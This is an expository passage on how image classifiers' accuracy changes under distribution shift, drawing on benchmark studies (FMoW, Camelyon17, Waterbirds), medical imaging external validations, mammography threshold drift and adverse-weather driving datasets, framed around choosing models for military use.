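If several firms' models lie on one rising line, the model with the best ordinary score is also the best choice for the new theatre, and the tester can pick it without any labelled images from there. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

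She can't tell from the ranking whether even the best model is good enough. For that she needs the slope and intercept of the line, which differ from shift to shift. The direct way to find them is to score several models on labelled images from the new theatre, but she can then score her chosen model on those images too. The line is then mainly useful for later versions, because she can forecast each retrained version's accuracy in the theatre from its ordinary score without labelling more images, as long as the training source and the theatre both stay much the same.

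The very high R² values are also partly due to how much the models differed. They ranged from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to strong neural networks, so their scores were widely spread, and a line can fit widely spread scores well even if individual models fall slightly off it. A buyer usually compares finalists a point or two apart, where a small departure from the line can reverse their order. On iWildCam, the line accounted for only about half the variation among models trained from scratch, so a narrow win on the ordinary test there is weak evidence that a model will also do better under shift.

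### Effective robustness

A model can score higher under shift because it is better at everything, or because it copes with the shift better than its ordinary score would suggest. Miller and colleagues use the term effective robustness, from earlier work by Taori and others, for the second kind of gain. With a and b as the slope and intercept of the line for models trained only on in-distribution data, it is

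effective robustness = A_out − Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(A_in) + b)

On the invented line, a model that scores 90 per cent on the ordinary test and 80 per cent under shift has an effective robustness of about 6 points, because the line predicts 74. A buyer shouldn't choose a model on effective robustness alone. A model that scores 80 per cent on the ordinary test and 65 per cent under shift is about 5 points above the line, but it is less accurate under shift than a model on the line that goes from 90 to 74.

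Pretraining on other data might raise a model's accuracy under shift above what the line predicts, since those data may contain variation that the training set lacks, but the results depend on the task. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on FMoW, accuracy rose on both old and new satellite images, but the models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a different line. The team guesses that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera in a forest but not with satellites, which all look straight down. If this untested guess is right, drone video taken at an angle should gain more from pretraining on ordinary photographs than satellite images do.

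They also ran ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and its remake without fine-tuning. Nothing in these models' training favors either test set, so any remaining drop must come from harder images, much like the first bracket in the WILDS decomposition. The models scored more evenly on the two sets but still did worse on the remake. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training bias and partly from images that are harder, at least for current methods, though people do about equally well on both sets.

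Two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary line in the same test. Miller and colleagues also cite a parallel study in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning continued. More recent scores from Morelli and colleagues are also mixed. Fine-tuned CLIP appeared to show effective robustness on iWildCam but not on FMoW.

Newer work makes it harder to say where the gains come from. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that web-scale pretraining has dramatically raised benchmark results, but leaves open whether fine-tuning methods have improved at all. Making a model robust to one kind of shift also does not always help with others. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested a "robust" CLIP on naturally occurring hard images in classification, segmentation and question answering, and it did worse than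 plain CLIP in most cases. A vendor who claims that a model is "robust" should therefore specify the shift. Web data presumably include few infrared or radar images of military vehicles, so there is less reason to expect web-scale pretraining to help with those sensors.

### When a better score means worse accuracy elsewhere

In Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, no usable line relates accuracy at the training hospitals to accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, equivalent to guessing on a two-way task, to 95 per cent at the new one. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced this scatter. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove it, and ImageNet pretraining did not reduce it.

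Miller and colleagues suspected that near-duplicates caused some of the scatter, since many patches come from the same slide. They simulated this by building large datasets from altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 photographs. Repetition in the test set increased the scatter far more than repetition in the training set. A test set with ten thousand frames of the same six vehicles may therefore be closer in value to six images than to ten thousand different ones.

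The type of noise also matters. When the team added independent random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10, the fit dropped to an R² of 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² was 0.93. Much electronic sensor noise is closer to the independent pixel noise.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten Camelyon17 networks and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed this by sampling too narrow a set of models. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of points on the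 plot. They then tried five more datasets and found inverse relations on four.

The reason is easiest to see in Waterbirds, a partly artificial dataset from that group of five. In training, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, and at test time the pairing changes. Relying more on the background makes a model more accurate on the familiar pairings and less accurate on the others. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a model with standard training that averaged 81 per cent accuracy on Waterbirds but only 34 per cent on one of the unusual pairings. Features like the background are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the object. A developer who keeps the version that scores best on ordinary validation data may be selecting for reliance on shortcuts.

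Wrong training labels can reverse the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a version of FMoW in which the region partly predicts the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the models reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. When training stopped before the models had memorised every label, the relation was positive again, though weaker.

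A wrong label has no explanation in the object itself, so a model can reproduce it only by using details that don't matter, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. They prove a bound for a simple linear model that uses k of them. Under certain conditions, a shift in those features turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

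Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the nuisance features, γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest margin by which the model gives a positive answer. With the other quantities held fixed, Γ grows with k, so a model that uses enough nuisance features is almost certain to fail. In the paper's synthetic experiments, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift when some labels were wrong, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

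The noise level in the satellite experiment was extreme, and a real dataset with a few per cent of bad labels may not behave this way. Two precautions are still worthwhile because they take little effort: having a second person relabel a sample of the training images, and being suspicious of a model that fits its training labels perfectly when those labels are known to contain errors.

### Averages that hide failing groups

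Even when the line rises for the whole test set, it can fall for some groups of images. In an invented example, model A has a better home score than model B. On three quarters of the new images, A scores 70 per cent and B scores 72. On the remaining quarter, A scores 95 and B scores 60. A's average across all the new images is 76 per cent and B's is 69, although B is the better model for most of them.

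*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method of searching for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do worse under shift. The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which new images each model classified correctly. An optimiser then looked for a set of images, of a chosen size, on which ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift were as negatively correlated as possible. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation covered about 40 per cent of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, a quarter of those from another, and 6 per cent of the sketches in PACS, a dataset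 of objects in several artistic styles.

A search this free might always find something, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that had played no part in choosing it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method wasn't just collecting hard cases. Some of the groups also made medical sense. For example, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

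In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the team, says that the best average model could be the worst one for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data. The correlations support a weaker claim, because they show only a tendency across many models, and a correlation of −0.3 was enough for a subset to count. The search also needs labels for the new images and many models. For Camelyon17 the correlation stabilised only after about 610 models, so a defence programme with five bids can't run this analysis.

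*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many standard benchmarks produce the line because they leave out the shifts in which shortcuts do harm. If so, a neat line on such a benchmark is little help in predicting accuracy in a theatre where the shortcut no longer works. This seems right, but FMoW's shift over the years is real, and a force whose problem resembles FMoW can still use the line.

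The usual defence against hidden groups is to list the likely ones beforehand and score each separately, but this requires more than a handful of images per group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups in all but one dataset had two examples each. Because a model can get two images right by luck, validation scores for the corrected models were well above their test scores and sometimes indicated the wrong training settings.

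### Estimating accuracy without labels

A tester may have thousands of unlabelled images from a theatre, and several methods estimate a model's accuracy on them without labels. The simplest uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled validation images. The tester finds the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 exceed. If 700 of 1,000 images from the theatre exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy there is 70 per cent. The method works only if confidence relates to accuracy in about the same way on both sets of images.

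Another method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where models' accuracy under shift follows a line when plotted against their ordinary accuracy, agreement between pairs usually follows nearly the same line. Only in those cases can the tester fit the slope and intercept from unlabelled images and use them to convert ordinary scores into estimates of accuracy under shift, which the ranking alone doesn't provide.

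*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows the four methods that did best overall. Invariance measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered. Label transport compares the mix of labels a model predicts on new images with the true mix in the validation data.

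| Dataset | What changes | Confidence threshold | Invariance | Agreement | Label transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | remade test set | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| FMoW | year and region | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | camera | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | water birds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
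| CelebA | blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The last three rows are subpopulation shifts. In each, the test set is a single group for which the model's usual shortcut gives wrong answers. In CelebA's training photographs, most of the blond people are women, so models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence will overestimate such a model's accuracy on this group. Methods that use agreement between models have a similar weakness, because models that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistakes.

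Some of the most negative figures probably result from the labels rather than from shortcuts. Every image in each of those three test groups has the same correct label. Better models give more uniform answers, which are further from the mixed labels of the validation set, so label transport predicts lower accuracy for better models. Yu and colleagues checked whether identical labels could also explain the failures of five other methods, including the confidence threshold and agreement. They tested these methods on one PACS category at a time, where all the labels are again identical but there is no strong shortcut, and the average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. Shortcuts therefore remain the best explanation for the failures of those five methods, though the check covers only one dataset.

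Even a high rank correlation in the table doesn't show that a method's accuracy estimates are close to the true values. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect rank correlation. On FMoW, a tester could reasonably use the confidence threshold to choose between models, but before using it to certify that a model is right 80 per cent of the time, she would need to see how far off its estimates had been.

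### Detecting that the data have changed

Shift detectors aim only to raise an alarm when incoming images no longer resemble the training data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried three open-source toolkits on aerial scenes. They trained three networks on one collection and tested them on two others, using only the classes that the collections share. The weakest network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent on one new collection, and the strongest network's fell from 97.9 to 93.3 per cent on the other.

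Two of the toolkits compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 new images with a reference set, using statistical tests on the network's internal features. Larger windows generally detected the shift more often. One test detected it consistently with 16 images, while another rarely did until the window was larger. The published detection rate covers only shifted windows, so it doesn't show how often a test would give a false alarm on familiar images. False alarms matter because an operator who gets one every hour will switch the detector off.

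The third toolkit scores each image separately, usually in under a millisecond, but is far less reliable. Its methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random shifted image as stranger than a random familiar one (guessing gives 0.5). With the true-positive rate set at 95 per cent, the false-positive rate was between 83 and 88 per cent, which is too high for a drone crew to use. Shortcuts also weaken this kind of detector. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that detection got severely worse as the link between background and label in the training data grew stronger. The hardest inputs had the familiar background but none of the objects. For a vehicle detector, such an input could be an image of empty desert where all its training vehicles had stood.

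An alarm also doesn't show how much accuracy has dropped. The aerial collections differed from the training data in several ways at once, and the drops ranged from under 5 points to almost 14. A change of season might trigger every test without reducing accuracy.

### Military conditions that resemble the exceptions

Classifying buildings in commercial satellite images is close to the FMoW task, where both the line and the confidence threshold ranked models well. A force doing this work can reasonably choose a model by its ordinary test score, then check the model's accuracy in its worst region before relying on it.

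Many targeting problems look more like Waterbirds. If a developer photographed the enemy vehicles on one test range and the civilian traffic elsewhere, a model could predict the label from the background alone. The competing models would all have trained on the same images and could share this shortcut, so they might be confident and agree while being wrong. A window test might detect the new terrain, but it could not show whether the models had been using the old terrain to recognise the vehicles.

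Labels are another weak point. Where nobody can check a vehicle on the ground, analysts' mistakes stay in the training data, and a large model trained long enough can memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues found that under these conditions, models with higher ordinary test scores did worse under shift, though their data had a much higher rate of label errors than a competent team of analysts should produce.

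Deliberate deception breaks the assumption behind the line. In the toy model, the points line up because the direction of the shift does not depend on the models. An opponent who has captured a system, or who watches what it misses, can choose a direction that hurts that system in particular. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can then become highly non-linear. Two models with equal laboratory scores may then perform very differently, and the tester cannot tell from those scores which will do better.

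In all of these cases, a modest number of labels from the theatre is more useful than a more sophisticated method of predicting accuracy. With 300 independent labelled images, a score of 75 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

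## What happened when medical imaging models moved to new hospitals

The WILDS benchmark couldn't show how often a change of data source lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where accuracy fell. Medicine offers a fairer sample. Many developers of diagnostic models have run an external validation, which tests a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data, and several teams have since collected the published results, both good and bad.

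### How often accuracy fell

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched for peer-reviewed tests of this kind published between January 2015 and April 2021, and found 83 studies of 86 algorithms. They compared each algorithm's performance on data from where it was developed and on data from elsewhere, mainly by AUC (another name for AUROC), the chance that the algorithm scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one.

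Of the 86 algorithms, 70 did worse at the new institution. The loss was at least 0.05 for 42 of them and at least 0.10 for 21. Ridley reports in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that 46.5 per cent changed little in either direction and fewer than 5 per cent gained 0.05 or more. A hospital that bought one of these algorithms had about an even chance of a noticeable loss. It could not have judged its risk from the algorithm's published study, because Yu, Mohajer and Eng found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss.

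These losses are not shift gaps, because the new patients may have been harder or easier to diagnose than the original ones. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson mentions an external set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward cases. Yu, Mohajer and Eng advise caution when a model performs better on external data, both for this reason and because data may have leaked between the two sets. They also raise possible publication bias. If developers tend not to publish failures at a second hospital, the true losses are larger than the published ones.

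Earlier papers, from 2015 to 2019, show a similar pattern. In a review in *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), only 77 of the 535 articles had comparable results. Performance in those 77 fell by 6 per cent on average, with results ranging from a 4 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss.

Reviews from 2026 cover narrower fields, and their results vary more than any average shows. Three rows of the table come from *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, one from *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (uveal melanoma is an eye cancer), and one from *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*.

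| Task | Measure | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease from brain scans | accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Parkinson's disease from voice recordings | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Parkinson's disease from handwriting, new language | balanced accuracy | about 82% | about 38–65% |
| Uveal melanoma | AUC | 0.864 | 0.931 |
| Oesophageal cancer, response to treatment (pooled studies) | sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.73 |

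In the Parkinson's review, models using brain scans mostly kept their performance on external data, while those using voice or handwriting did much worse. One plausible reason is that speech and writing vary with language as well as recording equipment. The melanoma gain may reflect a difference between the two groups of patients. In the oesophageal review, internal AUC rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUC drifted down. The evidence is thin, with only 16 external results, but it gives no sign that newer models have made external testing unnecessary.

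A review can also miss a loss of accuracy at new hospitals if it compares different models. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), which covers eye photographs, found nearly the same sensitivity in studies with external validation (0.91) as in studies without it (0.90). Because these were separate groups of studies, the similar figures don't show that any one model kept its accuracy when it moved.

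### A model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well models detected pneumonia at new hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled on 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. They trained models on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

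| Training data | Test: same source as training | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The model that scored 0.931 in the last row scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when the team tested it on each hospital separately. Pooling the data had barely improved its ability to tell patients with pneumonia from those without it within a hospital. In the pooled data, over 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the other images came from NIH. If someone draws one image with pneumonia and one without at random, nearly three quarters of the pairs set a Mount Sinai case against an NIH patient without pneumonia, and a model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues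 confirmed this by ranking patients solely on their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty, so cropping out the token would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital.

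The team then tested the effect of disease rates. They built training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled data and was 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance clearly inflated the score on the pooled data. It is less certain that it harmed performance in Indiana, because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

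The model trained on data from both hospitals also had the largest drop in Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but it still scored highest there of the three. As with effective robustness, a buyer should judge a model by its score at the new site. A large drop is mainly a reason to check how the developer measured the home score.

Some of the difference in disease rates came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two sources. If a military developer merges image collections from two agencies, and the collection with most of the targets comes from a sensor that leaves a recognisable pattern in its images, a model could likewise learn to use that pattern to predict targets.

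Systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had a similar problem early in the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined published systems that appeared accurate and found that they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. The researchers blame the way the training data was collected, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts.

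Later work located some of these shortcuts in a specific dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that respond only to image properties such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 patients from others, the dataset contains a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the patients in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. A developer can run this check before training a diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that more data from the same sources would not necessarily help.

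### When the disease becomes rarer

The pneumonia data also offer a real counterpart to the invented vehicle classifier whose alarms became less reliable as targets became rarer. With p as the share of patients who have the disease, Bayes' rule gives

odds that an alarm is correct = (sensitivity / false-alarm rate) × p/(1 − p)

The odds that an alarm is correct equal the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) divided by its false-alarm rate (the share of healthy patients it flags), multiplied by the odds that a patient is sick. The ratio depends on the model, and the odds that a patient is sick depend on the hospital. At Mount Sinai, the model that Zech and colleagues trained there flagged 95 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 56.8 per cent of those without it, a ratio of 0.95/0.568, or 1.67. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of patients, so the odds that an alarm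 was correct were 0.87, meaning about 46 per cent of alarms were correct. At NIH, where 1.2 per cent of patients had pneumonia, the same ratio would give odds of 0.02, and only 2 per cent of alarms would be correct.

When the team actually tested this model on NIH images and reset its threshold to catch 95 per cent of cases, 1.4 per cent of its alarms were correct. Almost all of the fall therefore came from the rarity of the disease. The rest, from 2 to 1.4 per cent, came because the model read NIH images less well. For a model that also caught 95 per cent of cases at NIH to match this model's share of correct alarms at Mount Sinai, it could flag only about 1.3 per cent of patients without pneumonia. No model in the study came close to that. AUC does not reveal this problem because it compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, however many there are of each.

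### New machines and old thresholds

Most diagnostic models produce a score, and the hospital sets a threshold above which a patient is called back. A new machine can move all the scores up or down. Blum, Morant and colleagues (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026) ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 breast X-rays from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The algorithm scores each examination from 0 to 100. The team found that a single threshold of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and false alarms over all the data, and then chose a separate threshold for each machine.

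| Machine | Flagged at threshold 23 | Cancers flagged | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

At the common threshold, the algorithm missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens. With a separate threshold for each machine, it flagged almost a third fewer examinations in total and caught four of the 12 cancers it had missed on the Philips. Blum and colleagues still judged its performance on the Philips poor, and suggested that some clinics may have to stop using the algorithm on certain machines.

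The radiologists had found those cancers on the same Philips images, so the images contained enough information to detect them. According to an executive of the company, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the result, though the company has published no details. The Philips figures are uncertain because they are based on only 35 cancers. The team also chose the thresholds using the same data it used to measure performance, which makes the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they would on new data.

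A change of this kind appeared during live use in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first tested Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system caught 54.1 per cent of the cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, and raised slightly more false alarms. Both percentages are low because the team also counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. The team then connected the system to two services with 12 screening sites, where it read 9,266 new cases without influencing anyone's care.

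The system flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old data under a comparable definition of cancer. The system still ranked the women well, but its threshold for flagging them was now wrong. A reviewer who checked only AUC would have found no loss of performance.

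The team had set the thresholds on images from about 2016, and newer machines had arrived by the time the live test began in late 2023. In the historical data, the system flagged 10.9 per cent of examinations from a newer Hologic model and 6.3 per cent from an older one. But human readers were also recalling patients less often and the mix of patients had changed, and it isn't possible to tell from the study how much each change contributed. A drone operator who installs a new camera should expect a similar problem and recheck the alarm threshold, even if the new camera is better.

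### Images the system can't use

Accuracy figures usually cover only the images a model accepts. In Thai eye clinics, Beede and colleagues (2020) found that poor image quality could stop a screening system from giving a grade. The patient then needs a new photograph or a human reader, and the laboratory score doesn't include that extra work.

The mammography studies also exclude some examinations from their results. Blum and colleagues left out about one in six of their 28,016 examinations. Of these, 4,256 came from a site whose machine was incompatible with the algorithm for most of the study, and the algorithm couldn't process another 485 because of technical faults or incomplete images. Google's system doesn't accept images of women with breast implants or examinations with more than the four standard views. Kelly and colleagues therefore conclude that services would have to keep a second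 human reader available.

Existing clinic procedures caused difficulties too. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed used paper worksheets, which software can't act on, to pass cases from one reader to the next. The national screening software had no automatic way to record the system's results, and it required a reason for every recall, which the system did not supply. In a simulation, replacing one human reader with the system cut ordinary readings by 46 per cent, but 60 per cent more disputed cases needed a further opinion.

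For a military test, this suggests reporting the share of images a system rejects along with its accuracy on the rest. A detector that rejects a fifth of the images and is right on 95 per cent of the rest gives a correct answer on 76 per cent of all images.

### Local thresholds and monitoring

Kelly and colleagues' trial shows what local testing involves. They chose a threshold for each service from its own past images, ran the system silently for about two weeks, compared its recall rate with that of the human readers, and reset the threshold without retraining the model. They wanted the system to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the reset, it flagged 6.7 per cent of women at one service, which was within the limit, and 10.0 per cent at the other, which exceeded it by more than three points.

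They monitored the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. Like the label-free estimates of accuracy discussed earlier, it is only a proxy. A rising rate can mean more false alarms or more disease. A low rate can be worse, because it can mean the algorithm is missing cancers. At the common threshold, the Swiss Philips machine had the lowest recall rate of the three, and the algorithm missed a third of the cancers. A monitor set to detect only high recall rates would not have flagged it.

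Monitoring sensitivity directly takes a long time when the disease is rare. The live trial found cancer in 0.79 per cent of women, so the 3,678 women in its first phase would include about 29 cancers at that rate. If sensitivity fell from 90 to 80 per cent, the expected number of missed cancers would rise from three to six, and chance could easily produce that difference. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 150 to 200 cancers in a particular group of women to test whether the system serves that group as well as human readers do.

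Drift can also occur within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. AUC was 0.76 on the set that supplied the training data and 0.67 on the other, which overlapped with the first in time but continued for almost a year longer.

The models change as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) notes that commercial mammography products receive regular software updates. A threshold that a hospital set for one version may therefore be wrong for the next. Regulators have responded with predetermined change control plans, in which developers state in advance which changes they intend to make and how they will test them. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise the plan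 together with the product, and the developer may then make the listed changes without a new application each time. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on their products' performance after sale.

Rules on model changes cover only part of the problem. In both mammography studies the model stayed the same, and the problems came from differences between machines and, in London, probably also from changes in patients and human readers. The developer may not hear about such changes unless the hospital reports them. An armed force that contracts for retraining should therefore also require its units to report new sensors, new software on old sensors and new flying heights.

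### What a pass at one site proves

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Augment like there's no tomorrow* that external validation can expose a failure but can't establish that a model is robust. Nobody can fully describe how another hospital's images were produced, so nobody knows why a model succeeded on them, and a model that succeeds at several hospitals may still fail at the next.

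A shortcut can also be present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to find the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then pass tests at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss the untreated emergency department patients who need the diagnosis most. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external data alone can't ensure that a model relies on real signs of disease. Similarly, a launcher detector that learned to recognise prepared firing positions could pass tests at sites in several countries but fail when crews parked under trees.

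Pohjonen and colleagues propose adding artificial shifts to testing, like those in the benchmarks that preceded WILDS. The tester applies a known change, such as blurring or compression, to every image in a test set and compares the model's scores on the original and changed images. The team used 15 such changes at increasing strengths and found that models trained with current methods were very fragile. Because the tester knows what changed, she can identify the cause of a drop in score, which she can't do with data from a second hospital. She also needs no new labels. But she can only apply changes that she has thought of and can simulate, and a filter can't imitate a new patient population or a different labelling policy.

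Another response is to narrow the aim of each test and repeat it. A hospital only needs to know whether a model works on its own patients with its present machines, and a test on recent local cases measures that directly, whatever the reason for the model's success. The London trial supports this approach, since two weeks of local images revealed a problem that a large study of past data from the same two services had not prevented. The hospital has to repeat the test because the result no longer applies when a machine or the patients change. Local testing still doesn't solve the chest-tube problem unless it separates untreated patients from treated ones, so the tester has to know enough medicine to suspect that the tube is affecting the results.

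### What the findings depended on

Each of these results required hospitals that had no part in building the model. Without Indiana's images, Zech and colleagues would have had only the AUC of 0.931 to report. In the London trial, the people who ran the screening services could compare the system's results with their own readers' results for the same women every week.

These tests also required knowing which patients were really ill. The Swiss team linked the screening records to a cancer registry, which showed cancers the radiologists had missed, and the British team followed past patients for 39 months. Even in medicine, not every study has labels this good. The pneumonia labels came from radiologists' reports, many of them read by software. They recorded what a doctor had seen on the image, not a confirmed diagnosis. Studies of live use are still rare. Of the 13 studies in *Deep Learning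 Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a review of three-dimensional breast imaging, 12 used past cases.

Finally, the teams published their results, even when they were bad for a product. Blum and colleagues named the algorithm, its version and the machine on which it did poorly, so any clinic with that combination can check its own threshold. Yu, Mohajer and Eng could count 70 algorithms out of 86 that lost performance only because developers had published the lower score alongside the higher one.

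## What weather, geography and road exposure did to automated driving

Research on automated driving includes much faster shifts than research in medicine. A car can drive from sunshine into fog within minutes, and its software has to cope at once. When a hospital's images change because it has bought a new machine or is treating different patients, staff can usually retest a model before they rely on it again. The driving research also includes the crash record of a commercial fleet that has covered hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver.

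### Fog, night, rain and snow

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pavement or car, to every pixel of an image. *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset for testing segmentation in bad conditions. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, the ACDC dataset contains 1,000 images each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night, all from Switzerland. Its 19 classes come from Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes in clear weather, so a developer can score a model trained on Cityscapes against ACDC without changing the labels.

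Some earlier datasets added synthetic fog or rain to Cityscapes images. This keeps the scene and its labels fixed, but the result depends on how well the effects imitate real weather. Real images were scarce. The ACDC paper found fog, night, rain or snow in only 1,346 of the 10,000 images with segmentation labels in BDD100K, a large driving dataset. If a model's score fell by ten points in all four conditions, its average over a test set with that mix would fall by less than 1.5 points.

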